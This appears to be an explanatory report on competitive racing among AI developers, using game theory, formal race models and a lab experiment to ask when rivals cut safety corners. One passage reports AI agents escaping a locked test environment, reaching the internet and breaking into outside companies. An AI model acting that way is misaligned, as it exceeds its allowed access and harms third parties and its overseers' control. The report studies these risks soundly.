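# Coordination problems among private AI developers: corner-cutting, monitoring and enforcement in a race with many competitors

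## Why is safety a coordination problem among private AI developers?

A coordination problem arises when several parties would all prefer one outcome, but each, deciding alone, has reason to act in a way that produces a worse one. Overfishing in a shared sea is a familiar example, and AI safety may be another. Private companies train the most capable AI systems and compete for customers, capital and staff. If one company spends months making a system less dangerous, a rival can overtake it in that time. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

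A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its safety effort is the time, staff and computing power it uses, and the revenue it gives up, to make its systems less dangerous. Corner-cutting means putting less effort into safety than the developer would choose if its rivals had to match it. By this definition, a developer that tests a model only briefly because it believes the model is harmless is not cutting corners. It may be making a bad mistake, but competition did not cause the mistake, and a rule binding its rivals would not correct it.

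### The developers in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead AI development. Their best models are closed, so customers pay to use them over the internet and cannot download them. On November 17 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with 61 points. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). In the ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on October 27, Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind the leader.

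The ranking also depends on who is judging. On Arena, users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google held the first three places there in the week to November 22 and Meta held the fourth, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). No company has a secure lead, and the ranking can change within a few weeks.

The companies trailing the leaders include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China and Amazon in the United States. Several of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of these models about three months behind the closed leaders. Many other firms train no frontier model and build products on an open-weight one, partly because of price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model at 60 percent of the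 price of the closed leader.

### What a developer can cut

The most obvious way for a company to save time is to cut testing. It can give its evaluators one week with a new model when they asked for four, and they will find fewer of its faults. It can release the model before the safeguards against misuse are ready, planning to add them later. It can skimp on security, for instance on the controls that protect the model's parameters from theft, because these also slow down its own researchers. It can publish its test results late or leave out unfavorable ones. It can also move staff and computing power from safety research to making the next model more capable, which may do no visible harm for years.

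Developers can also cut corners on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release, where outsiders easily overlook it. A developer that uses an untested model to work on its own code gains speed immediately, and customers never see the risk. But the harm can reach people outside the company. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the episode among the causes of that summer's alarm. The incident shows that a model can do harm before it is released, though it does not prove that OpenAI cut corners.

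*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI disasters might come about, lists evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment among the points where competitive pressure may act. It adds that whether competition does affect them has to be established case by case.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this situation. Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 12 units of profit. If they move at the same speed, each earns 6. If only one cuts corners, it moves faster and earns 10, while the careful one earns 2. But if either company cuts corners, it creates a risk of a serious accident that would drive customers away from the whole industry. Suppose the expected loss from this risk is 3 for each company. A company that cuts corners alone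 then gets 10 − 3 = 7, and its careful rival gets 2 − 3 = −1. If both cut corners, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. In the table, A's profit comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A cuts corners** | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

If developer B is careful, developer A earns 7 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A earns 3 by doing the same and loses 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both cut corners and earn 3, when both could have earned 6 by being careful. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes about a similar table.

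Promises don't help here, because even if A convinces B that it will be careful, B still does best by cutting corners. A fine of more than 1 for cutting corners would reduce the company's payoff from 7 to below 6, making care the best response to a careful rival. A fine of more than 4 would make care the better choice even against a careless rival. The prisoner's dilemma therefore calls for enforcement, which means penalizing developers found in breach of their commitments. Enforcement in turn requires monitoring, which means gathering evidence on whether developers are keeping those commitments. If a company expects to escape a fine of 2 half the time, the expected fine is only 1, which is too small to make care the better choice.

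Now change one number. Let the accident be worse, so that the expected loss to each company is 5 instead of 3.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too (6 against 5). If B cuts corners, A still does better by cutting them too (1 against −3), because the damage is already done and A can at least keep its share of the market. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together and who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. It has two stable outcomes, both careful and both careless, and which one the companies reach depends on how confident each is that the other will be careful. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above 80 percent. In the prisoner's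 dilemma, A would do better to cut corners however confident it was in B. Companies in a stag hunt therefore mainly need assurance about one another, and monitoring matters chiefly because it lets honest companies show that they are honest.

The coordination problem depends on the shared loss exceeding the 4 units that a company gains by pulling ahead, and on a second careless company adding nothing to that loss. If each careless company added a separate loss of 5, each company would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, and there would be no coordination problem. In other cases, the companies may have no common interest in restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which players earn more in a single round when both are unsafe (2 each) than when both are safe (1 each). Only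 the risk that builds up over many rounds turns the game into a dilemma.

Sources differ on whether the developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios calls their position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Writing about states, Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt because it is so dangerous even for the winner. The companies' own statements don't show which game they are in, because in both games each developer wants the others to be careful and so has reason to say it would slow down if everyone did.

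### Why the usual incentives may fail

Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety, with each competitor lowering its safety effort in response to the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, attribute this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to three forces that make carelessness expensive in established industries. Buyers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, or go elsewhere. Liability law lets injured people sue. Regulators set a minimum standard and fine companies that fall below it.

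Buyers, regulators and lawsuits may each put only weak pressure on AI developers to make their systems safe. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for danger, and learning from failures is a poor substitute if a failure may be irreversible. Developers and regulators may not know how risky a system is, and companies can move abroad to avoid regulation. Lawsuits deter less when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, since it cannot pay more than that. If progress is very fast, courts and legislatures may act too late.

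Another factor is the externality, a cost of one party's action that falls on others and so does not enter that party's decision. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer, and Askell and colleagues expect much of the harm from AI to fall on bystanders in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The tables above do not include bystanders' losses.

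Even a developer without rivals would spend too little on safety for these reasons, and competition lowers that spending further. When one company cuts its safety effort to move faster, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. In the extreme case that Askell and colleagues describe, this continues until winning is barely worth anything to the winner. An agreement among developers could at best undo the effect of competition and restore the level of safety that suits the developers, and bystanders might reasonably want more.

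The argument's acknowledged weak point is its assumption that being first is worth a good deal. Companies that enter late can often learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and they all have less reason to hurry when that advantage is large. Competition also does not always push companies to cut corners on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates.

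Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation easier, and the stag hunt table shows how they work. One is trust, the probability that A assigns to B being careful, and the others are the four profits A might receive. Cooperation becomes more likely as A's profit rises when both are careful (6 in the table) or only A is (−3), and as it falls when only B is careful (5) or neither is (1). If A's loss from being careful alone fell from 3 to 1, A would need to be only 67 percent sure that B would be careful, instead of 80 percent. The paper therefore proposes correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' intentions, doing safety research jointly, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding high standards.

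Joint research has a free-rider problem, because each company can benefit from what others contribute without contributing itself. If one company pays for a safety method and publishes it, every rival can use it for free, so each company has some reason to wait for the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that companies will therefore invest too little in safety, even when everyone sees the common benefit.

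Trust requires credible commitments as well as good intentions. A commitment is credible when others can expect a company to keep it because the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Askell and colleagues quote a promise that shows why this is difficult. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise includes no penalty for breaking it and no outsider to judge when a project has come close.

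### More than two developers

Coordinating on safety gets harder as the number of companies grows. Take the 80 percent threshold from the stag hunt, and suppose for simplicity that it applies to the chance that every rival is careful. Suppose also that A is 95 percent sure that each rival will be careful, independently of the others. With four rivals, the chance that all of them are careful is about 81 percent, so A should be careful too. With five, it is about 77 percent, so A should cut corners, even though it trusts each company as much as before.

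Companies also disagree about the danger. Suppose A expects to lose 5 from an accident and B expects to lose only 3. A would then be careful if B were (a stag hunt), but B would cut corners whatever A did (a prisoner's dilemma). A knows this, so it cuts corners too, despite being more worried about accidents. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one thinks as B does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for cases where the least cautious party determines the outcome for everyone.

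An agreement needs terms that each member prefers to staying out, and a company that is behind has less to protect than one that is ahead. Violations are also harder to detect when there are more companies. Two companies can watch each other closely, but ten companies form 45 pairs, and it is harder to tell which of the ten is responsible when something goes wrong. A vague agreement makes this worse because each company can claim that it complied.

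### How companies differ from states

Much of the writing on AI races has countries in mind. Companies are under different pressures, and outsiders have different holds on them.

Many AI developers are startups that lose money quickly and need investors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fear for survival, on top of the race for market share, pushes their care against rare disasters further below the efficient level. This is plausible because a firm that may run out of money next year has little reason to pay for protection against an accident that may never happen. In September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies called for slower development, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large stock market listings (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI, however, said it would hold off on listing for the year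 while it continued its safety efforts.

Employees are a natural source of evidence about a breach because they see internal deployment and shortened tests that outsiders cannot. They can also quit and speak out. *The AI Race Has No Brake* (Barber, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on quitting Anthropic that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Developers also compete for employees, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes the ever-growing pay packages used to attract them.

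Courts can order companies to pay damages or hand over documents. Companies are also subject to competition law, unlike states negotiating an AI treaty. Agreements between rivals are suspect under that law because they can harm customers. A price war, for example, is a coordination problem for sellers, but customers benefit when sellers fail to solve it.

The largest difference is that companies have a government above them. It can impose the same limit on every developer at once, so that no company loses its place by obeying. It can also back an industry's self-regulation. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, and they suggest that this may be because a federal regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions. But a government may want the race to continue. Huamani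 and Chan describe a White House that has endorsed the competition because it does not want to lose the American lead over China. American rules also do not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek in the way they bind Anthropic.

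## When does competition push developers to cut safety, and do more rivals make it worse?

The payoff tables above gave each developer only two choices, careful or careless, but a real developer can cut safety a little or a lot. Several researchers have built mathematical models that allow for this. In most of them, competition lowers safety when safety work slows a developer down and a small lead brings a large reward. More rivals usually lower safety further, though there are exceptions, and some people in the industry reject the models' assumptions.

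### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on a simple model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n developers competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

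A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the developer gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the rival. With e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity between companies need not involve ill will, since e can be the part of the prize that the losers miss.

The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score, which is enough to beat any fully careful rival when µ is 0.5 but rarely changes who wins when µ is 10.

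Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium depends on what the developers know. Suppose that none of them knows any capability, even its own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the state of AI research in 2013. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A developer that lowers its own safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each additional win is worth s × e to it, because a rival's success would have left it with 1 − e instead of 1. But the wins it would have had anyway, 1/n of the time, are now more likely to end in disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

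If each developer knows its own capability x and nothing about the others, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak developers therefore take the biggest risks. They rarely win, so the extra danger rarely leads to disaster, while a little more speed raises their small chance of winning by a large proportion.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable developer wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader sets s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake it.

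| What developers know | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

If two developers with µ = 1.5 and e = 1 know nothing, both choose a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Lowering safety by another 0.01 would raise a developer's chance of winning by 0.67 percentage points. That would raise its expected payoff by 0.005, but the added danger would lower it by the same amount. Both would be better off if they had agreed on complete safety, because each could then expect 0.5 instead of 0.375, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma, but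 with a continuous range of safety levels instead of two choices.

If each developer knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger of the two has a capability of 1 on average, so the average safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If they also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The lead is 0.5 on average, but safety is complete at 1 and a larger lead adds none, so the chance of disaster is slightly higher, at 52 percent. The next table repeats this calculation for other cases, all with µ = 1.5.

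| Chance of disaster | Developers know nothing | They know their own capability | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five developers, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two developers, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five developers, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Going from two developers to five raises the danger in every column. When developers know nothing, a cut in safety still raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, but the developer now wins only one time in five, so it suffers less often from its own carelessness. An exception arises when developers know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak developers take risks in that case, and the most capable of five is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 percent with two developers and 0.5 percent with five.

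Lower enmity between developers always reduces the danger, because a developer takes less risk to beat a rival whose success it would accept. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

The most surprising result is that developers can become more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. When a developer knows nothing about its rivals, most of its safety cuts make no difference to whether it wins. A runner-up that knows it is 0.1 behind knows exactly how much caution it must give up to win, and the leader has to cut its own safety to keep the runner-up from trying. When capability matters a great deal, knowing everyone's capability is much more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because the leader takes risks whenever one rival is close behind, which happens more often than all the developers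 being weak. The lower half of the table shows cases where it is not worse.

This result depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states instead of companies and includes luck, so a lead only improves the odds of winning. In this model, rivals cut safety drastically when they learn they are close, but ease off when they learn they are far apart. The safety gained when they ease off outweighs the safety lost when they are close, unless small leads nearly decide the race. It is therefore usually safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than only their own. Leading AI companies publish their test scores and are close together, which is when this knowledge does the most harm. But they have changed places within weeks without any of them dropping out, which suggests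 that small leads have not decided much so far.

### How much faster than a common rule?

The formulas above contain no dates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds them by modeling a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do.

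In this model, delay gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, and a year of research reduces the danger of every later AI model by almost two thirds. But each extra month is also another month of living with AI models that are already dangerous. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps its own business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. Arriving early helps a developer win the prize. Against two rivals who are level with each other, a one-year lead raises its chance from 33 to 55 percent.

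Racing developers go faster than they would jointly choose for two reasons. First, there is an externality when a developer's speed adds to the danger, because the developer considers the possible loss of its own business but not of its rivals' businesses. Second, a developer that arrives earlier gains a lot by taking the prize from someone else, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from that transfer.

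To compare the two, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. Under a common rule, one limit that binds every developer at once, developers would accept a month's delay that removed 0.25 percent, just enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing developer requires Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount on later profits (0.25 percent), κ is the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning (7.5 percent), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). With three developers, this comes to 0.75 percent from the discount plus 7.5 percent from the contest, or about 8.3 percent, 33 times the figure under a common rule.

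| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

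The common rule in this table is close to a complete halt. Developers still reach the end of the period because their computing power keeps doubling, reaching almost 3,000 times its starting level after 69 months. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would achieve much less.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 percent research share is also assumed, and Gan set κ so that three racing developers would choose it. The model therefore cannot show that developers race this fast. If they do, and the other assumptions hold, impatience and disregard for other companies' losses explain only a small part of it (0.75 out of 8.3 percent), and something like a contest for a prize must explain the rest.

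It is less certain how much of the danger comes from the contest. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But if each developer first starts counting all the danger its own research adds, that alone lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards contributes only 39 percent of the total reduction. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither share is the single correct one, and Gan also reports their average, 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and a common rule lowers the chance from 25 to 3.8 percent.

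When the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no value of κ makes developers choose a research share of 50 percent. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the failure covers some cases that forecasters take seriously. If κ stays at 7.5 percent, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race even harder, because speed also shortens the time they spend exposed to danger.

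The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the externality alone would then push developers past the assumed speed, without any contest. Median estimates of the danger in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though Gan points out that the chance in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. The most important assumption may be that safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, developers in this model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because delay would only add months of exposure to the danger.

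### More rivals, and one that holds back

In Gan's model, a developer accepts a month's delay only if it removes enough danger. That threshold rises from 5.0 percent with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The share of computing power spent on capability research jumps from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, at which point it takes all the power not used for safety. Jumps this large make the size of the effect unreliable. If a month's lead improved a developer's chance of winning half as much, three developers would spend 8 percent on capability research instead of 50.

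The direction of the effect is more robust. The figures above assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, individual developers may slow down when there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

In Gan's model, each extra company brings its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divided a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In their model too, adding firms increased speed, reduced safety and raised the risk of disaster. They also found that above a certain number of firms, each firm expects to lose from the arrival of artificial general intelligence, yet all of them race toward it.

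Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe harms a company whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the argument further, with a model in which players race as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe. Each player's loss is the same whoever causes the catastrophe, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting a rival move first. In the stag hunt, a larger loss encouraged care because two careful companies could avoid the accident altogether. A company that expects a rival to go ahead regardless cannot rule out an accident by being careful itself.

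Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic about what one company can achieve by holding back alone. They argue that if a firm can convince its rivals that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down as well. Gan's figures are less encouraging. If one of three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

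If one developer shows a little restraint, its rivals may not slow down. In Gan's model with N developers, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that every developer keeps, which is three times with three developers and eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Developers in the model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot later reward a careful rival or punish a careless one, as they could in models of repeated play.

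In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. No one could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger that its work added.

Real releases differ from those in the model because they come late, so the publisher keeps a head start, and because companies hold some of their research back. The findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Releasing an AI model's parameters is different from publishing how to build the next one. Gan interprets catastrophe as misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the model does not count the harm that criminals could do with published work.

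### When companies wait for each other

The models so far leave out a latecomer's chance to learn from the leader's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a product now, or test it privately and decide later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe. If it isn't, the company pays for the harm and withdraws the product.

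Suppose that a safe product earns 1, an unsafe one costs its maker 1.6, and the chance that a product is unsafe is 40 percent. Releasing it at once then loses 0.04 on average (0.6 − 0.64). If private tests are perfect, the companies together do best by waiting for the results. Suppose also that a company that goes first keeps 60 percent of the market when a rival joins it later. The extra 10 percent over an even split has value only if both products turn out to be safe. If the two products always share the same faults, that happens 60 percent of the time, so going first is worth 0.06. Both companies rush because this gain exceeds the loss of 0.04.

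If the faults are independent, both products are safe only 36 percent of the time, and releasing first is worth 0.036. Each company then waits if it expects the other to wait. But if both release at once, they share the market and the losses. Each then loses only 0.02, so a company that expects its rival to rush will rush too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Competition can cause such a race even where liability law aligns a single company's interests with society's.

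The similarity of AI systems therefore makes a race more likely when tests are good, but can make it less likely when tests are poor. If two companies' products have the same faults, one company's release is the best available test of the other's product, so each would like the other to go first. Sometimes only one company releases its product, or neither does, although both would have earned more by releasing together. As the probability of a fault rises, the companies first rush, then wait for each other, and finally would not release anything even if they cooperated.

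All this applies only to mistakes that a company can reverse, because Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing an unsafe product ends the harm. A developer can learn from a rival's chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not from a catastrophe that destroys both companies. When the danger is of that kind, developers lose the reason to wait but still face pressure to go first.

### Cheaper computing power and better safety methods

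A government could relieve some of the pressure by making computing power cheaper, so that developers can do more safety research without falling behind. But developers could also use it to build more capable systems, which may be harder to make safe. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) worked out when cheaper computing power makes the outcome worse.

In the model, a developer uses computing power Xp on performance and Xs on safety. Its performance is p = B × Xp^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are s = A × Xs^α × p^−θ. A and B are constants, α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with the computing power used on each, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

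For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent, because the extra safety work does not offset the added danger from a more capable system. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. Nobody has measured θ for the dangers that matter most, so we cannot tell from the model whether cheap computing power is good or bad for safety.

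Subsidizing one careful developer doesn't always make the race safer either. A very large subsidy does, because it puts the developer so far ahead that it can turn its attention to safety, but a modest one may increase the danger. Jensen and colleagues also considered a developer that is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In many cases it was safer to subsidize its less careful rival, because the rival cuts safety more when it falls behind than the careful developer does. These results come from computer calculations over many sets of parameter values, and Jensen and colleagues say they are not proofs.

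Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but can also lower the risk of disaster when there are few firms. They therefore see merit in limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Better safety methods and higher safety budgets can also reduce risk less than expected, because developers respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, making each month of safety research 25 percent more productive would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers had kept the same speed, but they sped up and it fell only to 66 percent. When every developer had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they put all the rest into capability research, and the chance fell to 53.6 percent. With the same safety spending, a common rule on speed lowered it to 4.1 percent.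 Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety takes a unit off the developer's score, but for some products the opposite is closer to the truth. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. In such a market θ is low or even negative, and competition pushes companies toward safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also predicts that fierce competition will lead to considerable investment in safety for many types of accident. Customers will leave a coding assistant that deletes their files, which gives its maker every reason to fix it, but they have no such reason to leave over a one-in-a-thousand chance of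 a disaster that has never happened.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, disputes that pressure to release models must reduce safety work. Rinehart argues that the same pressure has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. One such tool, Petri, has one AI system try to draw another into deception, sabotage and other bad behavior over a long conversation, and a separate model scores the result. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored considerably better on this test during 2025 while also becoming more capable.

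These scores count against the claim that more capable models must behave worse, but they don't show that competition caused the improvement. xAI faced the same competition, but Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". Rinehart also accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices spread because they help it compete. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic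 has published them.

Amodei is thus disputing the assumption that safety does nothing to help a developer in the race. Changing this assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model lowers the risk of disaster. Suppose that better staff or more loyal customers make up for a quarter of the speed a developer loses with each unit of safety. This is equivalent to raising µ from 1.5 to 2. With two developers and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 25 percent to zero if neither knows any developer's capability, and from 52 to 42 percent if both know everyone's. If safety made up for all the lost speed, no developer would have any reason to cut it.

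The evidence for this effect is one chief executive's account of his own company. Amodei also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and admits to a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Recruits can compare published policies before they choose an employer, but they are unlikely to know whether a company gave its testers four weeks with its last model or one, so they are unlikely to reward the longer testing.

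## Do competitors cut corners in practice?

The models above assume that developers work out their best choice and take it. To learn whether competition affects real decisions this way, researchers have paid people to play simplified races, and journalists have gathered documents and testimony from AI companies. The experiments have clear rules, but no AI company takes part in them. Although the documents and testimony concern actual AI developers, nobody can observe how those developers would have acted without rivals.

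### People in an experimental race

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. They paired strangers and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Unsafe, each earned 2 units, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

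Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum. Domingos and Han set this maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs. At 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race (the average length under these rules) and what the participants did from the second round on.

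| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe | Participants' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

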